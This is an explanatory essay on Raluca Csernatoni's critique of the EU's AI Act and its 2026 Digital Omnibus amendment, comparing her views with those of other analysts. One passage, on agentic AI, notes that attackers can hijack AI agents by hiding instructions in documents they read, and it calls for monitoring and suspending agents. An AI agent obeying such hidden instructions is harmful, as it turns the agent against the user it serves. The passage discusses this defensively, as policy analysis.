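# Raluca Csernatoni on the EU AI Act and the EU's deregulatory turn

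## The AI Act and how the EU revised it, 2024 to 2026

Raluca Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and works on European security and defence, focusing on emerging technologies such as AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Raluca Csernatoni*. Her main assessment of the European Union's AI policy, the May 2025 paper *The EU's AI Power Play*, argues that the EU is loosening its rules even though its real weaknesses are underinvestment, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure.

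The most important of those rules are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for AI according to the risk it poses. In July 2026, before the heaviest of these duties had begun to apply, the European Parliament and Council amended the act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI by a year or more. It also added two bans and gave new powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so "deregulation" describes only part of it.

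### How the act works

The act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* illustrates with examples. The EU bans practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, only if the systems meet a long list of requirements. Systems at the third level, such as chatbots, carry disclosure duties. The great majority of systems fall into the lowest level, which carries almost no duties.

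Most of the compliance work concerns high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against all these requirements, which some providers may do themselves and others must leave to an outside body. The easiest way to pass is to follow harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law they support. The standards for the AI Act were late, which became one of the official reasons for the delay.

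One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is through its use. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating borrowers. A provider working in a listed area can still avoid the high-risk category if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it has to document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

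The other route covers AI in regulated products, such as robots that assist in surgery. It applies when the AI is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. For products under the Section A laws, which cover medical devices, toys and lifts among other things, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under the Section B laws, which cover sectors such as civil aviation, hardly any of the act applies directly, and the EU has to write corresponding requirements into each sector's legislation. Much of the bargaining in 2026 was over which products belonged in which section.

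The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter because they have no single use by which to rank them. Under Commission guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (a measure of computation) and it can generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports. Providers must give the public and the authorities information about how they trained the model, including a summary of the training data, and must respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice to that end, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

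Under the AI Act's original schedule, set out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans were to apply from 2 February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and most other rules, including those for the high-risk uses in Annex III, from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were to apply from 2 August 2027.

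### From the Draghi report to the amending law

Pressure to revise the act began almost immediately. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered the report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He listed the regulatory burden on technology companies among the reasons Europe was falling behind. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, traces the amendment to that report and to another by Enrico Letta on the single market. National leaders took up both reports in October, and in their Budapest declaration of 8 November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution" that would drastically cut administrative and reporting burdens.

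The Commission responded on 29 January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year plan that drew on Draghi's recommendations and promised to cut reporting burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. In its 2025 work programme, published on 11 February, the Commission put simplification at the centre of the year's legislation and announced that it would drop the AI liability directive, a proposed law that would have helped people claim damages for harm caused by AI. On the same day JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. European leaders had themselves called for simplification three months earlier, though the timing could suggest that Brussels was giving way to Washington.

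In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that amends several laws at once. The Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. It calls the programme simplification, while Csernatoni calls the shift a deregulatory turn. The AI amendments came in the seventh package. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to a Parliament statement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Commission first wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of the standards, with fixed dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, chose fixed dates instead.

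Negotiators faced a deadline, because without a new law the old high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. Talks on 28 April ended without a deal, which Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes to disagreement over Annex I, the list of product laws. Negotiators reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May, and Parliament's two lead committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

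The provisional agreement on the law came in May, and in a letter of 13 May the Council undertook to approve it. Some accounts date the law's adoption to that month, but Parliament did not vote until 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers in Luxembourg, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. The two presidents signed it on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

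### What the amendment changed

| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, with four extra months to add machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market |
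| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on "nudifier" systems and AI-made child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify the postponement by citing the late arrival of standards and guidance and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Some systems can avoid the rules for longer than the postponement's sixteen or twelve months. Under the act's transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the amendment makes clear that selling one unit in time exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 can therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the requirements,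 provided its maker doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The change is permanent for industrial machinery. Parliament and the Council moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The law calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The Commission's drafting will determine whether machine builders have lighter duties or the same duties under a different law.

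The change was weaker for products that stayed in Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the act's requirements there. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", on which the whole product route depends. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

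Relief for smaller firms is mostly procedural. Small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may now set up parts of the quality management system in a simplified way, which the original act allowed only microenterprises to do. "Small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized class, may now use simplified technical documentation. For most infringements, their maximum fine is also now a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while large companies face whichever is higher. The lower cap does not apply to fines for banned practices.

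The new bans, by contrast, tighten the Act. They followed a scandal in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. The EU now prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it built the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. Because of the second condition, the ban can also cover general image generators. Users break it only if they set out to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

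The law also concentrates supervision in the Commission's AI Office, which becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office may inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. National authorities keep supervision of some fields, including law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

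### What stayed in force

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the act, says the amendment rolled back nothing that already applied, which is true except for one minor duty. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now have to "take measures to support" such knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level.

The other deadlines did not change. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content became compulsory on the same day for new systems and on 2 December for older ones.

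The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also began on 2 August. It could now investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines, a year after the companies' duties took effect, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

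National enforcement is weaker. A week before the ban on nudifier systems took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

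## What Csernatoni argues went wrong

Csernatoni began explaining Europe's weakness in AI before the deregulatory turn. While the AI Act was awaiting its final votes, she doubted that rules alone would make the EU a leader in the technology.

### Her position in 2024

In *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI*, published weeks after negotiators agreed on the act, Csernatoni (2024) praised the EU's commitment to responsible AI but warned that the EU could not rely solely on the "Brussels effect". Anu Bradford, a law professor, coined the term to describe how firms and governments outside the EU adopt its rules.

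Csernatoni developed the point that March in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The G7, the United States and China had by then produced their own AI rules or guidelines, so other countries had more than one model to copy. She wrote that parts of the act might still influence global markets, but that Europe's efforts alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. She also saw little evidence that the EU could lead in the technology itself without more investment and major technology companies.

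The March paper also contains an early version of her 2025 argument. She called the choice between innovating and regulating a "misleading question", because clear rules can give people the confidence to use AI. She also asked who benefits from popular stories about AI. The story of an AI arms race, for example, might lead governments and companies to neglect safety whether or not anyone was really racing. In 2025 she was similarly suspicious of the story that regulation kills innovation.

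Between those two papers, though, she gave regulation more of the blame. Her November 2024 chapter in *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* by Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024) discusses "responsible research and innovation", the EU's policy of building ethics into the development of technology, and gives the AI Act as an example. Csernatoni conceded that this approach might slow fast-moving fields, discourage risk taking and favour established companies over start-ups. A month later, in *Europe's Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership*, Csernatoni (2024) listed "low private funding, fragmented markets, and regulatory burdens" as the reasons Europe trailed in AI. She also argued there that high standards could be an advantage, since they might attract companies that value compliance.

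### The argument of May 2025

Five months later, in *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) treated regulation as a much smaller problem. By then the Commission's simplification programme was under way, and she feared that the EU was giving up legal protections in the hope of catching up with the United States and China.

Csernatoni first argues that Europe can have both regulation and innovation. The AI Act leaves most AI systems alone. She argues that transparency makes businesses and consumers more willing to trust and use AI, and that strict privacy law can push companies to become good at techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. In her view, critics have imported from the United States much of the argument that Europe must choose between the two, and have misled European start-ups with it.

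These are reasons to think that the act need not hurt innovation, but she offers little evidence that it doesn't. For instance, she writes that serious developers already comply with it. In May 2025 that was weak evidence about the cost of compliance, because most of the act's duties did not yet apply.

She then argues that companies and national governments had already weakened the act during the negotiations. Her chief example is Article 2, which exempts national-security uses of AI. She says this effectively lets governments use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, for example at protests or borders, and that the exemption also covers private companies that supply the police. She attributes such changes mainly to a group of member states led by France. Parliament had wanted to ban most remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other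 bodily features.

Csernatoni's description of Article 2 is too broad because it conflates national security with ordinary police work, which the act does regulate. In March 2024 she herself described the limits on live facial recognition, which police may use only with a judge's authorisation and only to search for victims, prevent terrorist threats or find suspects in specific crimes. In 2026 she described the exemption more narrowly, as covering systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes. That still leaves a serious gap, whose size depends on what governments choose to call national security. But the exemption mostly frees governments from the act's rules. It doesn't help a company that sells hiring software, so it is weak evidence that the act is lenient towards business.

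In Csernatoni's account, Europe's real obstacles are a shortage of investors willing to take risks, a market split along national lines, and dependence on foreign companies for cloud computing. European start-ups that can't raise enough money at home turn to foreign investors or move abroad. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of Europe's cloud market, which she considers a security risk as well as an economic one. As a warning, she cites Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine depends on, which Washington seemed willing by March 2025 to use as leverage.

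Csernatoni does think rules are part of the problem. In her chapter for Balfour and colleagues, she had named "regulatory disparities" among the things that fragment the EU, and in the 2025 paper she accepts that simpler rules and consistent implementation across member states can help. So she objects to weaker protection, not to all simplification. She doesn't say how to tell the two apart, which makes her argument hard to apply to a law like the Digital Omnibus on AI, which contains both.

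Csernatoni argues that Silicon Valley, which supporters of deregulation often cite, grew on public money. The US government paid for research, defence projects and early-stage companies, and that spending produced the internet, GPS and the technologies on which Apple built its products. Venture capitalists arrived after the state had absorbed the risk. She concludes that patient public finance, not deregulation, is the basis of lasting innovation.

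The history shows that public money mattered, but it doesn't show that light regulation was unimportant. Csernatoni claims that the United States leads because of state-backed investment and not because of looser rules. Her own account of Stargate, the American data-centre venture announced in 2025, points the other way, because private investors pay for it while the government helps with quicker land-use permits and guaranteed access to cheap energy and water.

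Csernatoni concludes that deregulation would do Europe considerable harm and solve few of its problems. Cutting reporting duties does not create venture capital or build data centres. She grants that lighter rules might improve competitiveness in the short term, but argues that they would also weaken democratic oversight, give the largest technology companies more power and reduce the EU's influence over other countries' rules. That loss of influence may be smaller than she implies, since a year earlier she had doubted that the Brussels effect would spread the AI Act's rules widely.

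### The AI liability directive

Csernatoni's main example of the deregulatory turn is the AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It covered non-contractual liability, meaning claims by people who have no contract with the party they are suing.

Someone who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. With AI, the causal link can be very hard to prove because the claimant can't see how the system arrived at its output. The directive would have introduced a "presumption of causality", meaning that under certain conditions a court would have assumed the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output unless the defendant disproved it. The claimant would still have had to prove the rest of the case.

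The critics Csernatoni cites had substantial objections. Some doubted that the directive would fit with the AI Act. Others pointed to overlaps with existing laws, including the EU directives on product liability, machinery, e-commerce and consumer rights, as well as national liability law. They feared that another layer of rules would create legal uncertainty, add compliance work and slow innovation.

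Csernatoni argues that the AI Act governs how a system enters the market, whereas the directive would have applied after something had gone wrong. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rates a shopkeeper as a bad risk and she loses money. Under the AI Act, an authority can fine the provider, but the fine doesn't compensate her. She has to sue for compensation, and the directive would have helped her prove what the software did. Csernatoni sees gaps particularly in cases of discrimination, breaches of personal rights, and purely financial losses like the shopkeeper's. Product liability law doesn't fill these gaps because it mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property.

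This is a stronger point than her claim that the withdrawal "erases critical legal safeguards". The directive was only a proposal, so people lost the prospect of an easier claim under one European rule rather than a right they could already use. They still depend on national laws, which differ from country to country.

She interprets the withdrawal as a signal to Washington and to technology companies that Europe is a good place to do business, although there are other explanations. She also objects that the Commission acted while Parliament, which had supported the directive, was still working on it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability legislation after incidents involving AI agents raised the question of who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale.

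### Investment, EuroStack and dual-use AI

Csernatoni wants the EU to spend far more on AI and to use public money to attract private venture capital, so that promising start-ups do not have to move abroad or sell to foreign buyers.

She also supports EuroStack, a plan for European technology at every level of the digital economy, from chips and computing to data and connectivity. The plan is partly inspired by India's public digital infrastructure. Nearly a hundred industry leaders, including Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud, backed it in an open letter to the Commission in March 2025. Csernatoni cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that full independence would cost €300 billion over ten years, with private investors providing part of the money. She doesn't explain how the EU should raise the rest. She questions whose interests American companies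 serve when they complain about regulation, but doesn't ask the same about EuroStack. OVHcloud competes with the American cloud providers and would presumably gain if Europe replaced them.

The remaining proposal concerns dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses. An algorithm that makes a factory more efficient may also be useful on a battlefield, and the AI Act does not cover military uses. Csernatoni worries that by promoting innovation quickly, the EU could help militarise AI without adequate safeguards. She proposes an EU-wide framework with common criteria for classifying systems with potential military or security applications. It would also define levels of risk, set up licensing, and align export controls and checks on end users across member states.

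This would be new regulation of a kind that governments have resisted. Csernatoni acknowledges that they demanded the Article 2 exemption because they wanted freedom to use AI for security and defence, but she gives no reason why they would now accept common rules so close to that field.

Together, the proposals form what she calls a "third way", in which strict regulation and an ambitious industrial policy support each other. The Commission has since combined industrial policy with lighter rules. Its June 2026 plans for European digital infrastructure go "hand in hand" with the digital omnibus, according to *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package*.

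### How much rules matter

Csernatoni writes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", puts off entrepreneurs and venture capitalists at the very start. Start-ups that fear long compliance procedures choose safer projects or leave. Her own account is some of the best evidence against treating regulation as a minor obstacle. If she is right, regulation, or at least its reputation, partly causes the shortage of venture capital, so she can't treat the two as separate causes.

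The concession means that how the EU regulates, and how it talks about regulation, affects the funding she considers decisive, though she does not estimate how large the effect is. This does not necessarily justify cutting the rules. If investors are reacting to a reputation the law doesn't deserve, clearer guidance might reassure them without weakening anyone's rights.

Her summary of the Draghi report errs in the opposite direction by giving regulation too much weight. She writes that Draghi found the EU's competitiveness problems "stem largely from inconsistent, restrictive regulation". His foreword does say that inconsistent and restrictive regulations hinder innovative companies at every stage as they try to grow, but that claim concerns only those companies, and he gives other reasons for Europe's weakness. In the long passage she quotes from the report, he attributes the productivity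 gap with the United States largely to the technology sector and doesn't mention regulation. By her own account, he also calls for investment in broadband, cloud computing and digital skills. Draghi wanted lighter rules, but he also wanted much of what she wants, so they disagree less than her paper suggests.

### Her later work and the postponement

The paper appeared in May 2025, six months before the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, and does not discuss a postponement. Csernatoni's evidence for a deregulatory turn was the dropped directive, the uncertain enforcement of the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), softer codes of practice and the Commission's plans for simplification.

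She came closest to the question two weeks later, in an interview with her Carnegie Europe colleague Sinan Ülgen, published as *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025). She told him the act was "more measured than its critics allege". She thought "a dose of pragmatism" could make it less divisive between Europe and the United States, but that the EU would lose credibility as a standard setter if it watered the law down too far. She did not define "too far", so the interview supports calling the postponement pragmatic, because the technical standards were late, or calling it dilution, because some systems will escape the rules for years.

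Csernatoni's commentary *Corporate Geopolitics* (2025) doesn't settle the matter. She published it on 30 October, three weeks before the Commission's proposal, and wrote about technology companies' power over states without mentioning the AI Act. She does extend her argument about dependence, writing that governments should find more suppliers, invest in technology at home and treat digital infrastructure as a strategic resource.

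Parliament had already voted for the postponement by July 2026, when Csernatoni returned to the act with Patryk Pawlak, a visiting scholar at Carnegie Europe. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) do not mention the postponement. They write about the danger that attackers will use or hijack AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. They write that Europe's problem here is "not regulatory volume but regulatory fit".

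Csernatoni argues that EU law assumes human operators and software that behaves predictably. An authority can test an ordinary product before sale and expect it to work the same way afterwards. But an AI agent's behaviour varies with the data it reads and the tools it can use, so a system that passes a security assessment today may be unsafe next month in a different setting. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In Csernatoni's view, it also places too much weight on the companies that develop models and too little on the organisations that deploy them and give them access to email, files and other systems. Even if a developer trains a model carefully, an attacker can turn it against its user by hiding an instruction in a document.

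Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want supervision to continue while a system is running. Deployers would have to monitor their agents, limit what they can do, record their actions and report serious failures, and it would have to be possible to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. In 2025, by contrast, Csernatoni was defending existing rules against cuts. She and Pawlak now think Europe will have to review almost its entire digital rulebook, though they expect the review to produce new duties as well as revised ones. The AI Act already requires some of what they want, including logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, but these are among the requirements the EU has postponed.

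## How other analysts explain the same events

Csernatoni treats regulation as a minor cause of Europe's weakness in AI, but some analysts think the AI Act does more harm than she suggests. Digital-rights groups share her alarm about the deregulatory turn but care less than she does about competitiveness. Others support the Act's aims and still want to revise it, because companies struggle with overlapping rules and unfinished standards.

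### A badly made law

Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, makes the mildest case against the act. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), he describes a growing perception in Europe that the quality of EU law-making has declined. He defends much of the act's design, partly because providers of high-risk systems need only reduce risks to an acceptable level. He worries most that investors can't predict what the law will require.

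The Commission may add uses to the high-risk list and change the test for which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company could spend heavily on a product it believes is low-risk, and the Commission could then reclassify it and destroy the business case. Meyers also doubts that the chapter on general-purpose models fits the industry. Lawmakers added it late, after the release of ChatGPT, and assumed that one company supplies a model and others build on it. But developers now train models partly on the output of other companies' models, so a provider may not be able to give the assurances the act demands.

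He expects enforcement to vary as well. One country may assign enforcement to its data protection authority and another to a product safety body, and the two may interpret the same principle differently. That happened with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Meyers is closer to Csernatoni than most of the act's critics are. He writes that other factors seem to play a much bigger role than regulation in the EU's weak growth, and he too regrets the loss of the AI liability directive. She wanted it for the people AI harms, whereas he thinks it could have clarified companies' responsibilities along the supply chain. They differ on why rules deter investors. She stresses Europe's reputation for strictness, while he points to the Commission's actual powers, though he thinks it could calm investors by explaining how it means to use them.

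*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an autumn 2025 essay on the blog Silicon Continent, goes much further and argues that the act and the GDPR will make Europe miss the AI transformation altogether. Its main example is teaching software that continuously adapts lessons to each child, skipping what the child already understands. An American entrepreneur building such software told the essay's author that he would stay out of Europe because the product would soon be illegal there.

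The act classes the software as high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes and directs learning, both of which Annex III covers. The entrepreneur would therefore have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. He would also have to drop the feature that detects and responds to pupils' frustration, because the act bans AI that infers pupils' emotions. The GDPR would also be a problem, because it requires companies to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, while an adaptive product improves by recording almost everything a child does.

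These are heavy demands on a small company with a useful product, but they don't make the product illegal. The entrepreneur could sell it without the emotion feature once he had met the requirements. They exist because software that misjudges a child could hold her back for years. One unnamed entrepreneur's plans also can't show how many companies stay away.

Silicon Continent cites Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, to explain how the EU came to write such a law. He says ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from settling its position, and that lawmakers then rushed to add rules for general-purpose models. Silicon Continent acknowledges that this can't explain the education rules, which are older, and attributes those to incentives. The EU's budget is about 1% of its gross national income and it has no direct power to tax, so officials who want to achieve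 something write laws, and are then reluctant to admit mistakes.

Csernatoni wants the EU to match strict rules with ambitious spending. That would be difficult if Silicon Continent is right that the EU writes rules partly because it has so little to spend. The essay's conclusion that Brussels has "no mechanism to encourage self-correction" looks weaker now, because the EU amended the act within a year.

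Vera Lúcia Raposo, who has studied the AI Act for the past couple of years, thinks the amendment to it corrected very little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog in September 2026, she welcomes the ban on nudifier systems but calls the changes overall "more cosmetic than real". Standards bodies are writing standards to cover healthcare, policing and education alike, and she argues that a standard that works in one field may be close to meaningless in another. The amendment lets a single outside body assess a product under several laws at once, but few bodies have the expertise to do so.

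Raposo also doubts that many companies will volunteer for the act's regulatory sandboxes, in which they test new systems under a regulator's close supervision, because they get little beyond guidance in return. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith escapes fines, but it remains liable for any harm and gets no tax relief or similar reward. The amendment creates an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller firms and gives national governments another year, until August 2027, to open their own.

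Csernatoni's objections to the sandboxes and assessment bodies hold whatever the deadline. She is less convincing on standards, because the people writing them lacked time, among other things. If they finish well before December 2027, the postponement will at least have solved the problem of lateness. She also doesn't mention the transfer of machinery to separate legislation, which went beyond changing a date.

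Raposo and Csernatoni both worry that the largest companies will gain. Csernatoni expects weaker rules to increase their power, while Raposo argues that complicated rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, money and time. Both could be right if the EU weakens its rules without simplifying them.

### A dangerous retreat

Two weeks after Csernatoni's paper appeared, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who leads the Equity and Data Programme at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, warned that even modest simplification could do serious damage. The Commission had said it would mainly cut reporting duties. But in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, Lazaro Cabrera (2025) pointed out that these include reporting serious incidents, such as injuries or violations of fundamental rights. Such reports may be the first sign authorities get of a danger that the provider's own risk management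 missed.

She also rejected the claim that the act merely duplicates the GDPR, because the act already explains how companies should meet its data requirements alongside privacy law. She cited the first omnibus, on corporate sustainability, as a precedent. The Commission presented that omnibus as a way to remove overlaps, but in her view it consulted mostly industry and stripped the laws of their core purpose.

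Csernatoni's main example of a loophole was that a provider could decide its own system wasn't high-risk, even if the system was used in a sensitive area. She said the provider need not notify a regulator, but didn't mention that the act required it to register the system in a public database. The Commission's proposal that November would have removed that safeguard. *A call to EU legislators*, a letter from the digital-rights group Access Now and its allies, put the saving to companies at about €100.

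On 13 November 2025, before the proposal came out, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions wrote to protest against the Commission's plans for AI and data law (European Civic Forum, *Joint letter*, 2025). In the full text, Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, the signatories predicted "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and demanded that the Commission stop all attempts to reopen the AI Act, the GDPR and related laws. They wanted the Commission to give companies guidance and tools to help them comply.

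Parliament and the Council later kept the registration duty, so the letter's most specific warning about the AI Act did not come true. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that signed the letter, still urged Parliament to reject the final text. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), written with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, providers no longer have to publish their reasons for exempting a system or the countries where they sell it. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether companies classify their systems honestly.

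EDRi fears that the machinery carve-out will leave workers unprotected from software that monitors them or sets their pace of work, because machinery law deals with physical safety. It also objects to lighter duties for small mid-caps, because a company with several hundred employees can still build a dangerous surveillance system. Finally, it opposes a provision that lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in any AI system. The original act allowed this only for high-risk systems.

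EDRi's broader argument is that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, giving companies strong reason to keep fighting after they lose the vote. The argument holds even if each of the 2026 changes was harmless, and it would apply equally if a future majority wanted to rewrite some other law. EDRi weakens its case by treating the missing standards as a matter for "implementation support". Guidance and money might have sped up work on the standards, but by the spring of 2026 they could hardly have produced them before August.

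These groups agree with Csernatoni that "simplification" is a misleading name and that the Commission is giving up protections too easily. But they opposed any reopening of the rules, while she accepts that simpler rules can help. Their case also rests on rights, so proof that the rules slow growth would not refute it, but it would weaken her argument that Europe can have both strong rules and a strong industry.

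Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a senior researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, called the act "a deregulatory regulation" in Social Europe's *The AI Act*, just after negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. She argued that the Commission and Council had always wanted a law that restricted the industry as little as possible, and quoted the commissioner Thierry Breton, who called the act a "launch pad" for European start-ups.

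She listed the exceptions that supported her view. Companies could escape the high-risk category through a set of filters. The ban on emotion recognition at work had an exception for safety, and she asked what would count as safety and whether workers would have a say. Lower fines for small firms might tempt large companies to hand their riskiest projects to start-ups.

The act imposed bans and duties where few had existed, so "deregulatory" is the wrong word for it. Breton's remark also shows only how he wanted to promote it. But the act did have loopholes, and the 2026 amendment widened one by extending the lower cap on fines to small mid-caps. Csernatoni agrees that the act contains large concessions, which she attributes to lobbying during the negotiations. Ponce Del Castillo thinks they reflect the law's purpose. If so, the changes in 2025 continued what the Commission had wanted from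 the start and were not a deregulatory turn.

### A sound law in need of repair

Other analysts support some revision but think the EU chose the wrong changes. *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, accepts that postponing the high-risk rules would buy time for standards, but argues that the omnibus would increase uncertainty. The original act already called for about two dozen guidelines and implementing acts, and the Commission promised more. Such guidelines take years to write, and the industry working parties that help draft them may not represent everyone. In practice, companies treat the guidelines as law, although elected lawmakers have no control over them.

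Bruegel wants the EU to abandon "excessive precaution" and let developers experiment freely in a much larger sandbox. It argues that the market punishes bad AI models long before regulators can. That may be true of a chatbot that annoys its users, but the argument works badly for hiring software, because the customer is the employer and a wrongly rejected applicant can't switch to a different product.

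Bruegel supports Csernatoni on fragmentation. It reports that conflicting interpretations among national data protection authorities delayed several advanced models in the EU by nearly a year, and it blames divided authority rather than the cost of compliance. But it wants much less precaution than she does. It also forecast that the omnibus would need at least a year, but the AI part took only eight months.

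Daniel Schnurr, a CERRE research fellow and professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, viewed the proposal more favourably. In *The digital omnibus*, Schnurr (2025) called it a set of "positive, albeit limited, steps". He thought the delay was reasonable because companies had little guidance, and noted that industry and campaigners had concentrated on general-purpose models and neglected high-risk systems. He also welcomed stronger sandboxes and more central enforcement.

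Schnurr doubts the strategy behind the changes. Like Csernatoni, he thinks lighter rules won't be enough, but he also questions the public investment she favours. He asks how "AI gigafactories", the large computing centres the EU is planning, would help European companies build businesses that can compete over the long term. Csernatoni calls for more funding but doesn't answer that question.

The best evidence for repair comes from interviews. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a white paper by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, all held in September and October 2025. The researchers chose companies of different sizes and sectors, along with civil-society groups. Most participants welcomed the AI Act in principle, and the white paper concludes that the main obstacle is overlapping EU laws, not the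 act itself.

The bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with checks that German banking rules already required. Makers of medical software faced conflicting rules on the CE mark, which a product needs before it can be sold. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before the mark, while the AI Act seems to require the mark first.

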